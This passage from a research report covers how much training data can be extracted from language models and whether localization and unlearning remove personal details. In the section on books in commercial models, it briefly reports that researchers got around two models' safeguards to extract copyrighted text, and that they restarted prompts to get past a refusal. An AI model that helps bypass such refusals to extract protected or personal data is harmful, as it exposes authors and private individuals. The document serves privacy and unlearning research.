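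## How much training data can be recovered from a model

The Hamburg authority considers extraction attacks impractical and Stout considers verbatim memorization rare, while the EDPB and the Munich court treat a model's output as evidence of what it contains. These positions depend partly on how much training data researchers have recovered and how they know the model did not guess it.

The first clear evidence came in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim training passages, some of them rare or sensitive, from a language model by querying it. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 follow-up found that extraction increased with a model's size and with the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. By then many people were using chatbots, and the usual test, which has a model continue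 a passage, worked less well on them because they tend to answer the user instead. Later that year Nasr and colleagues still recovered training text from ChatGPT. The longest string was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Researchers now mostly argue about how much models memorize and how to measure it.

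### The probability of a passage

A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a passage of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ,

P(passage | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has learned a 50-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A single attempt will almost certainly not produce it, even though the weights encode it. It would take about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each token had a probability of 0.99, the passage would appear in about 60% of attempts.

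These figures assume that the software picks each token at random according to its probability. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model would reproduce the passage every time. But greedy decoding would never reproduce a passage in which 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.999 and the remaining one has 0.4, if a wrong token in its place has 0.5. Random sampling would reproduce that passage about 38% of the time.

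The standard test gives a model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 exactly. A model with a low rate on this test may have memorized considerably more, because the test tries only one way of extracting the text.

### Comparison with text the model never saw

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have made two opposite mistakes. Some overstate memorization by counting any training text a model reproduces, even if it is short and predictable. Others dismiss extraction as evidence of memorization because models can also reproduce text that was not in their training data. Both groups need to know how often the model reproduces similar text it was not trained on.

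In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues gave a chatbot version of the open model OLMo 2 32B some Wikipedia passages and told it to repeat them. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training data ended. It was copying from the prompt in both cases, so the 70.1% figure is not evidence of memorization.

The same problem affects a method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

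Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They give every passage a score, such as its generation probability, and collect N control passages that resemble the one they are testing but appeared too late for the model to have trained on them. They then compute a conformal p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the tested passage) ÷ (N + 1)

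If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the tested passage, the p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.005. If the tested passage were an unseen passage of the same kind as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a p-value this low would occur at most 0.5% of the time. The researchers choose an acceptable false positive rate in advance and claim memorization only if the p-value is no higher than that rate. With 999 controls, they cannot usefully choose a rate below 0.1%, because the p-value is never smaller than 1 ÷ 1,000.

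The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so testing a million unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1% could still produce up to 1,000 false claims on average. The guarantee also depends on well-matched controls, which may not exist. For example, the model has almost certainly seen all of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, and there will be no new ones to use as controls.

For their main experiment on Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues used the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from entries in that data, dated 2021 to 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were not in it. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 under greedy decoding for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones. Testing only the older passages would have made the whole 7.54% look like memorization.

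For 50-token endings, the match rate was 0.74% for training text and 0.04% for text thought to be outside the training data. The 0.04% was a single match, and that text turned out to be in the training data. Long matches are therefore rarer than short ones but much better evidence of memorization. A method that uses probabilities instead of greedy decoding, and subtracts a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, found memorization in 2.64% of the 50-token endings and 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

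The same comparison could help with the song lyrics in the GEMA case. An expert could measure how often the model completes choruses of the same length from songs released after its training, rather than assume how well it guesses the words. The comparison would also help interpret Morris and colleagues' example of a model that returns the digits of 2¹⁰⁰. If the model does equally well on large powers unlikely to appear in its training text, it is probably calculating the digits.

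### Memorized passages that almost never appear

Cooper and colleagues also examined four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each with a newer book by the same author, such as Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025). They divided the books into overlapping stretches and computed the probability of each 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. They then removed from the newer book any quotations of text that could have been in the training data, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest remaining probability as the threshold for the older book.

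The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Probabilities this small can still be evidence, because a 50-token passage reaches 10⁻²⁷ if its tokens have a typical probability of about 0.29. The author's unseen prose never exceeded the threshold for its pair, so a passage that does is more predictable than the author's style alone would make it. But this comparison has no certified false-positive rate, because each threshold depends on a single book.

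By this measure, the model had memorized *The Da Vinci Code* most heavily, at 68.5% of the text, followed by *The Hunger Games* at 53.3% and Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* at 31.3%. When the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher than the thresholds, the shares were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

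Most of this text would never appear in practice. Producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the recoverable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or 18.7% if small differences in wording are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts.

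The legal question of whether the weights contain a work depends on the larger figure, while the separate question of whether the work is "straightforward to extract", Lemley and Cooper's test, depends on the smaller one. A researcher must already have a very improbable passage to compute its probability, so an attacker who doesn't have the passage can't use this calculation to recover it.

The results also show that memorized text can be many orders of magnitude more likely than comparable text the model has not seen. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain why such text can be recovered, even though a system with random output could eventually produce almost any text.

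### Books in commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the text of whole books could be recovered from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening and repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying more of the book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first *Harry Potter* book were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
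|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

A plain request worked on Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two models. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The Gemini run on *Harry Potter* cost $2.44 and the Claude run about $120.

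This evidence weakens the Hamburg authority's argument about effort, at least for famous books. The authority said an attacker would have to compare the output with terabytes of training text, but Ahmed and colleagues needed only a copy of the book.

The percentages do not measure how much of their training data these models memorize overall, because Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their 13 books for being heavily memorized by Llama 3.1 70B. In most experiments, they recovered no more than 10% of the text. They could not start extracting one of the 13, a romance called *The Duchess War*, from any model. They also could not start extracting a novel published in July 2025, which they included as a check because it was too recent to be in the training data.

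The table also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mainly reported the run that recovered the most. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again from the beginning of each chapter, so failing to extract a text does not prove that it is absent from the model.

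### Facts about people

Recovering whole books is a poor guide to recovering personal data, which often consists of short details. These are both easier to guess and easier to search for than a page of a novel. A date of birth in the past century has only about 36,500 possible values, so someone with the model's weights could compute the probability of each one and see which is highest.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, used a similar method to test what 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, associate with 200 people listed in Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia. Half had a strong web presence and half a weak one, judged by the page views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. Staufer tested five facts about each person: occupation, language, place of birth, citizenship, and sex or gender. The test set, WikiMem, expresses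 each fact in several wordings, 11 of which Staufer used. It also supplies 100 false values to compare with the true one.

The score starts from the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a sentence, which is lower when the model gives the sentence a higher probability. To correct for what a name suggests by itself, Staufer compares the sentence with versions that use similar-looking names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The full formula also has a baseline for an unnamed person, but this cancels out at the setting used in the study, which leaves

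score = average NLL with similar names − NLL with the real name

For example, suppose the model gives "biologist" a probability of 0.02 after "Jane Doe's profession is" and 0.005 after the same words with each altered name. The score is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005), or about 1.4. This leaves out the probability of the name itself, which is the same for every profession. The model passes for that wording if the true profession scores higher than every false one.

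Llama 3.1 8B passed for 38.8% of question wordings about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people, compared with about 1% for random ranking. When one successful wording out of 11 was enough to pass, the rate for well-known people rose above 80% for every type of fact. Staufer suggests that this lenient count may be closer to the GDPR's standard, since an attacker can reword a question. The lenient count also makes passing by chance more likely, because 11 independent random rankings would succeed at least once about 10% of the time.

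These results show that models associate facts with people who are far from famous. Llama 3.1 8B passed the test with at least one wording for 97 of the 100 lesser-known people. But these people have Wikidata entries, which most private individuals do not. A true value can also rank first among 101 options but be too improbable to appear in an ordinary answer.

Contact details are a harder test, because a model cannot guess most people's phone numbers. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public training data of three older models. When given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

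Even these low rates overstate what the model had memorized, because the prompt often contained most of the answer. The researchers measured this overlap as the length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer. For phone numbers, the overlap averaged 0.85 when the model succeeded and 0.18 when it failed. In many of the successes, the prompt contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by only one or two digits. When the researchers excluded prompts with a high overlap, recovery fell almost to zero in every language. When the prompt gave only a person's name and asked for their email address or phone number, the model was right about 0.06% of the time for email addresses and less than 0.01% of the time for phone numbers.

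Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly exaggerated how much contact information models memorize. Their test may underestimate memorization of email addresses, because many addresses contain the owner's name, and excluding prompts that overlap with the address also excludes addresses that the model did memorize. A comparison with addresses that were absent from the training data but overlap equally with their prompts would avoid this problem. The models tested are also old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. It may make little difference to the owner of an address whether a model memorized it or produced it from the name.

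### Repetition, size and prominence

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported cause of memorization, and it helps models memorize links between facts as well as whole passages. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models seldom matched a name to the right email address if the two had rarely appeared together in the training data, but often did if they had appeared together many times.

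A model doesn't necessarily memorize a text just because it was trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, although both were in the dataset of pirated books used to train it. The most likely explanation is that text from *The Da Vinci Code*, the more famous book, also appears in many other places.

Larger models have more capacity and generally reproduce more of their training data. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 50 characteristics of 100 famous people. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 that combined the share of its answers that were right with the share of true values it found. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47, while two small open models scored 0.16 and 0.19. The models also differ in their training data, so size may not explain the whole gap.

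In the WikiMem results, model size predicted scores less reliably than a person's prominence did. For lesser-known people, Llama's score fell from 22.4% with 8 billion weights to 18.7% with 70 billion, and a Mistral model with 24 billion weights scored about half as high as one with 7 billion. Staufer suspects that the developer of the larger Mistral model had filtered its training data or removed duplicates. When larger models did rank the true value first, the margin tended to be wider.

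Every model did better on well-known people, probably mainly because facts such as a famous person's birthplace appear on more pages and in more wordings. But Staufer measured web presence, not the number of mentions in the training data, so the effects of fame and repetition cannot be separated in this study.

How much training data can be recovered may also depend on how the model generates text. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. In comparable tests, Luo, Yu and colleagues found that these models leaked much less memorized personal information than ordinary models, though filling in fewer tokens at each step made exact recall more likely.

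### Recall and inference

A model's correct answer about someone may come from a memorized record, clues in the prompt, several indirect details in the training data, or what is common in the population. Staufer and colleagues stress that the output alone does not show which. In two studies, they had 303 adults from 19 EU countries check what GPT-4o associated with their names. The model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 characteristics, including sex or gender (94.4%), sexual orientation (82.9%), native language (77.8%) and eye colour (74.3%).

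The model could have inferred much of this without memorizing it. First names usually indicate sex, and names often suggest a native language. A model that answered "heterosexual" for everyone would probably also score well on sexual orientation. Accuracy averaged 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for the others.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, a fuller account of the same research, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) point out that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes. This is evidence that the model wasn't simply guessing the most common answer, but the test may have helped it. The model had to complete sentences in which the last word was cut to two letters. Some of these letter pairs were random, but others were the first two letters of the participant's true answer, and "bl" is a strong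 hint for "blue" whoever the sentence is about. The researchers corrected for what the model would answer about an unnamed person, which should remove some of this effect. A comparison with real people whom the model had never encountered would be more convincing.

A model can give an answer with high confidence without recalling it from training data. For invented people, some models confidently gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. A correct full date of birth is better evidence of recall, because a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. The models often gave such details correctly for famous people. For ordinary people, the study has little data on the most sensitive details. Participants worried most about their phone number, medical conditions and home address, but fewer than 3% chose to test the first two.

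A model can infer personal details from what someone writes, as in the Reddit experiment, without any record of that person in its weights. It can also get details it does not contain from a web search. Sherman (2026), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes a test in which the technology site Futurism asked the chatbot Grok about 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10. This is a serious privacy problem, but the test does not show that the addresses were in Grok's weights, because Grok can search the web.

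Turning search off does not always show how much a model has memorized. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Qwen3 Coder correctly recovered 8.2% of the facts about a group of scholars with search and none without it. However, it also refused 96.67% of the requests without search and none with it, so the difference may reflect refusals more than memory.

### How exposed is a private person?

Existing studies suggest that current methods rarely recover an ordinary person's phone number from a model's weights, but they give no reliable rate for today's leading models. The WikiMem participants all have public entries, the contact-detail study used old models, and the GPT-4o study mostly tested traits that a model could infer.

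A better study would recruit ordinary people and ask the model, with web search turned off, about details that nobody could infer from their names. The researchers would need access to the training data to count how many documents mention each person and each detail. They would also need a matched group of people whose details first appeared online after training ended. Questions about both groups would use the same wording, hints and number of attempts. The conformal test could then show whether the model did better on the people in its training data.

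Such a study would also have to be large. If a model exposed the phone number of one person in 1,000, a study of 303 people would have about a 74% chance of finding no exposed numbers. Even if a study of 3,000 people found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or up to 100,000 people in a model whose training data named 100 million. The EDPB's test for an anonymous model applies to every person in the training data, so a low average rate would not be enough to pass it.

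The average could also hide large differences between people. Someone whose address appears in one obscure document is probably at much less risk than someone whose address is in a court judgment that hundreds of websites have copied. It would therefore be most useful to measure how the risk rises with the number of mentions. Outside researchers can already measure this for open models with public training data, but for most commercial models only the developer has both the weights and the data.

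## Whether finding where information sits helps to remove it

An obvious way to delete an address that a model has memorized is to find the weights that hold it and change only those. This works only if a search method finds the right weights and changing them removes the address better than changing other weights would. Researchers have tested both conditions since 2023, and the results are less favourable than the success of editing tools such as ROME suggests.

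### Why nobody can check the search directly

A localization method produces a list of neurons or weights. Researchers can check that list only if they know where the information is, and in an ordinary model nobody knows. Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking one method against another is circular, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, and *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that different methods produced inconsistent sets of weights for the same memorized picture in image-generation models.

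Training another model without the record does not provide an answer key either, because nearly every weight would come out slightly different.

Researchers have therefore relied on indirect tests. Some change the weights that a method picked and see how the model's answers change. Others plant new information in weights they have chosen and see whether a method finds it. Neither test is conclusive, because changing a weight can alter an answer even if the information was somewhere else, and planted information may be easier to find than information from ordinary training.

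### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues had chosen which layers to edit partly from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, measured how strongly tracing pointed to each layer for each fact, and used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

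score = (probability of new answer after edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49 ÷ 0.98, or 0.5.

Tracing results barely predicted how well an edit at a given layer would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between how strongly tracing placed a fact there and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally make their changes, but editing within layers 4 to 9 usually worked for those facts too.

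ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, where the outcomes varied more. One task was erasure, which lowered the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

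Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others. Suppose the model computes Anna's house number by adding 5 from an early layer and 0 from a later one. A developer can change the answer to 6 equally well by raising the early layer's contribution to 6 or the later layer's to 1. The developer could also try to delete the number by making the later layer contribute −5, so that the model outputs 0. But the early layer would still contribute 5, and the number would come back if further training undid the change in the later layer.

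The right location may therefore matter little for correcting a fact but more for deleting it. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured only the edited model's answers. It also covered only short English statements and models of up to 6 billion weights.

### Planted sentences and memorized passages

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods of finding the neurons that hold memorized text, using both planted and naturally memorized text. For the planted text, they took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence they made a fresh copy of a model, picked a small random share of its feed-forward neurons, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite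 the sentence. They then used each method to look for those neurons and counted how many it found.

The most successful method overall, Hard Concrete, comes from research on shrinking networks. It learns a switch for each neuron, nearly always fully on or fully off, to find a small set of neurons that is enough for the model to recite the passage. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, the researchers planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons. Hard Concrete found 46.4% of those neurons when it could select 0.1% of the neurons in each layer, and 82.3% when it could select 0.5%. Random selection would find 0.1% and 0.5% of them, respectively.

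For natural text, the researchers collected about 500 passages that the same model had memorized in its original training. It isn't known which neurons store these passages, so they switched off the neurons each method selected for a passage and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by an average of 14.7 points on the other memorized passages. Because there were about 500 other passages, the model lost far more memorized text outside the target than inside it. Another method, integrated gradients, lowered accuracy on the other passages by only 4.9 points, but on the target by just 32.3.

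Some of the damage was to related text. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also hurt the model's recall of other mailing addresses, and similar interference occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether their methods had missed neurons specific to one passage or whether the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

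The planted and natural tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which is some evidence that success on planted text carries over to natural text. However, planted text may be easier to remove, as Ghosal and colleagues found with random strings.

### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing exactly where information sits in a model helps to remove it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and TOFU, a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They made 10% of the questions the forget set and the rest the retain set.

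The researchers first used three existing search methods to rank the value vectors, the lists of weights that feed-forward neurons add to a layer's output. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to the top 10% from each ranking. The score measured how much the model forgot at each level of damage to what it should keep, with 1 as the best possible score. On Llama, the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, while a random 10% of the vectors scored 0.529. On OLMo, the best search method scored 0.542 and a random choice scored 0.582.

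The searches might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, with all its weights free to change.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
3. They ran unlearning twice from that point, once on the vectors that had learned the forget set and once on a different random 10%.

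Knowing the true location made no clear difference. One unlearning method on Llama scored 0.619 when applied to the right place and 0.625 when applied to the wrong place. There were 16 such comparisons, covering four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of success. In every one, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance more than 30% of the time.

They also tried to rule out a weakness in the unlearning methods, which adjust weights only according to the model's final answers, by training each layer's output to match that of the same layer in the model from step 1. That model had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong 10% of the vectors reproduced its layer outputs about as well as changing the right 10%.

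A developer who knows where information sits still does not know what values the weights there should have. In this experiment, the developer could have restored the step 1 model exactly by saving the chosen vectors before step 2 and putting them back afterwards. No such copy exists for a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, among trillions of other tokens. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether the forgotten answers came back after further training, which is where the true location could matter most.

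### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues tested that in LACUNA, which uses personal details instead of general facts. They divided profiles of 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random and scattered across the network. The input token embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks of layers were not eligible.

They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of general text and text about the invented people, such as forum posts, reviews, short biographies, and questions with answers. Text about a person could change only the 5% of weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could change any weight. The models kept most of their general ability. For each of four details (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number), the researchers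 selected 200 people whose details the model had memorized. They put half in the forget set and half in the retain set, with each set's details stored in different weights.

LACUNA's precision score measures whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. Each weight is given a number, such as the size of its change, and the score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right location has a higher number than one from elsewhere. For example, suppose two weights in the right location change by 0.5 and 0.1, and two elsewhere change by 0.2 and 0.05. The weight in the right location changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and changing weights without regard to location gives 0.5. The researchers computed several versions of each weight's number and reported the version that gave each method its highest score.

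The experiment compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, a simple method that was given the true location and could change only the weights there. AlphaEdit changes selected feed-forward layers, MemFlex looks for parts of the network where the forget and retain sets pull the weights in different directions, and SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

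| | Tokens still correct, forget set | Tokens still correct, retain set | Change in general knowledge score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad (knows the location) | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

No ordinary method scored above 0.516 for any detail in either model. SimNPO therefore suppressed most of the email addresses while changing weights almost regardless of where the addresses were stored. OracleGrad changed only weights in the true location, and probably scored below 1 because it left some of those weights unchanged.

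The researchers then tried to recover the deleted details. They trained each model briefly on details of other invented people, prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set, and counted the people for whom it leaked a detail at least once. After AlphaEdit or MemFlex, the models leaked the email addresses of a large share of the people in the forget set. They leaked fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

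For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did. In the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO lowered the general knowledge score by 25 to 31 points, so some of its resistance there may come from broad damage to the model. In the smaller model, the score fell by less than 3 points when SimNPO was used on those two details. SimNPO's precision was barely above MemFlex's, yet it usually resisted the attack much better, so precision can't be the only factor in whether a detail returns.

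OracleGrad's advantage on email addresses may come only partly from knowing the location, because it also used a different training objective from the other methods and changed at most about 15% of the eligible weights. A fair comparison would run the same method on a different 15% of those weights and then try to recover the removed details. Boglioni and colleagues report no such run. Lee and colleagues made the equivalent comparison but did not attempt recovery, so their finding does not contradict LACUNA's.

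The task was also easier than a real request for erasure, in which a developer who deletes Anna's phone number has to keep other people's phone numbers intact. Some methods did badly in early trials when the forget and retain sets covered the same kind of detail, so the researchers always used different kinds.

### From imposed storage to natural storage

LACUNA suggests that precise targeting helps remove information when it is stored only in known weights. It provides no evidence that an ordinary model stores a person's details only in a small set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized.

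In a side result, neither model memorized the details well enough to use when each group was given only 1% or 2% of the weights. Lack of space was probably not the reason, because by Morris and colleagues' limit, 2% of a billion weights could hold about 72 million bits, and the phone numbers of a group's 200 people need fewer than 7,000. It is apparently hard to train such details into a few scattered weights while the rest of the network keeps changing. But this is not always so, since Chang and colleagues planted single sentences in 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons by training on each sentence alone.

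Some evidence that finding information helps to remove it comes from models that were free to store it anywhere. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for single lists of weights that encode a concrete concept by translating the weights into words from the model's vocabulary. Removing these lists removed the model's knowledge of the concept and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. This is promising for concepts that have such a readable list, but a private person's phone number probably doesn't have one.

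Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, studied what keeps unlearned information from returning. They called a weight critical to the forget set if it was large and its input was more active on the forget set than on the retain set. They scored 30 unlearned models by how concentrated the changes were on these weights rather than on weights critical to the retain set. The higher this score, the less information came back after further training on both sets, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The total size of the changes was a much weaker predictor, at −0.36.

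One proposed explanation for why removal can survive further training is that the changed weights have inputs that are active mainly on the forgotten text, so training on other text barely changes them. This protection weakens when an attacker also has the forgotten text, because training on it activates those inputs again.

This still has the circularity problem, because Chen and colleagues define the critical weights with their own formula and cannot show that the information was actually stored in them. The score mostly separates selective changes from diffuse ones, and it ranks diffuse methods only roughly. Selective changes also harmed the model's general performance. When the researchers removed knowledge about cyberattacks from a 14-billion-weight model by setting critical weights to zero, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU, which changes the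 weights more diffusely, left it at 78.2%, but much of the knowledge about cyberattacks came back.

How well a model separates its knowledge may matter more for removal than whether anyone can find it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models of 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia text. They steered biology into a reserved part of the network for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, so the models differed in how separately they represented biology from other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods without specifying where the biology was. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best separation lost about a quarter as much ability on other subjects under two of the methods. Under the third they lost about three-quarters as much, a difference within the margin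 of error. The steering may have changed other properties of the models, but the result suggests that separation helps even when nobody searches for the information.

### An experiment on naturally trained models

Wybitul and colleagues held the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. An experiment on natural storage could instead hold the model and the unlearning method fixed and vary only which weights the method may change. It would start with an ordinary model whose training data is public, and with several hundred real people whose details the model has demonstrably memorized. For each person, several search methods would each propose, say, 5% of the weights. The researchers would then run the same unlearning method three times:

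- on the proposed weights
- on a random set with the same number of weights in each layer
- on the whole network

Researchers would compare only runs that suppressed a person's details equally well and did equal damage to everything else, including the same kind of details about other people. Then they would train each model further, prompt it repeatedly, and count how many people's details came back. A model trained from scratch without those people's data would show how often guessing produces the same details. To tell a leak rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence, they would need about 200 people per condition, assuming each condition used different people.

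The design avoids the circularity because the test of a proposed location is whether details return, not whether the location matches another method's list. If details came back less often after unlearning on the proposed weights than on the random ones, searching would be worthwhile even if nobody could prove the search had found the true location.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the details might be spread out or the search methods might be poor. To check whether the experiment can detect a benefit when storage is confined, researchers could plant invented people's details in known weights of a copy of the model. They could also repeat the comparison with 1%, 20% and 50% of the weights. If resistance rose steadily with the number of weights and hardly depended on which weights they chose, the details would probably be spread across the network, and a better search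 would not help much.

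## Whether unlearning removes information or hides it

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. In the LACUNA experiment, some unlearning methods stopped a model from giving out many email addresses, even though they had mostly changed the wrong weights. Some of the addresses came back after a little further training.

### Retraining as the standard

Exact unlearning defines removal by comparison with retraining. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and S any set of models that training could produce. An unlearning procedure is exact if, for every S,

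P[unlearn(train(D), F) ∈ S] = P[train(D without F) ∈ S]

Retraining from scratch meets this standard automatically, because it is the process on the right-hand side. Records that were never in the training data cannot have influenced the weights.

Retraining is difficult because it takes so much computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. Retraining a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 15 million times as much computation as one pass over a forget set of a million tokens. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could collect many people's requests and retrain once, but each retraining would still discard the whole previous run. SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining, but only if the developer set up the training for it in advance.

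Some researchers relax the equation and require only that the two probabilities be close, much as differential privacy does. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all methods with such a proof apply to older kinds of model, such as image classifiers. Most unlearning methods for language models have no guarantee and simply adjust the trained model's weights until its answers look right.

### What the common methods do to the weights

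The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, while gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

−L_forget

For a single token with probability p, the loss is −log p. Gradient ascent raises this loss by lowering the score from which the network computes p, and it pushes that score down in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 99 times stronger when p is 0.01 than when p is 0.99, so the method pushes hardest after the model has already stopped producing the text. The loss also has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model's other abilities.

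Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that unlearning also causes damage because much of the text in a forget set has nothing to do with the information to be removed. For example, gradient ascent on "Anna's phone number is 555 0142" also makes the words "phone number is" less likely.

Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

−L_forget + α × L_retain

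The number α sets how strongly the method preserves other information. In the two-weight model, gradient ascent on Anna's fact moves the weights along her key and changes Ben's answer too. The retain term keeps Ben's answer fixed, so the weights can move only along (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't change his answer.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in 2024, weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. Let r be the probability that the current model gives the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The method minimises

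(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

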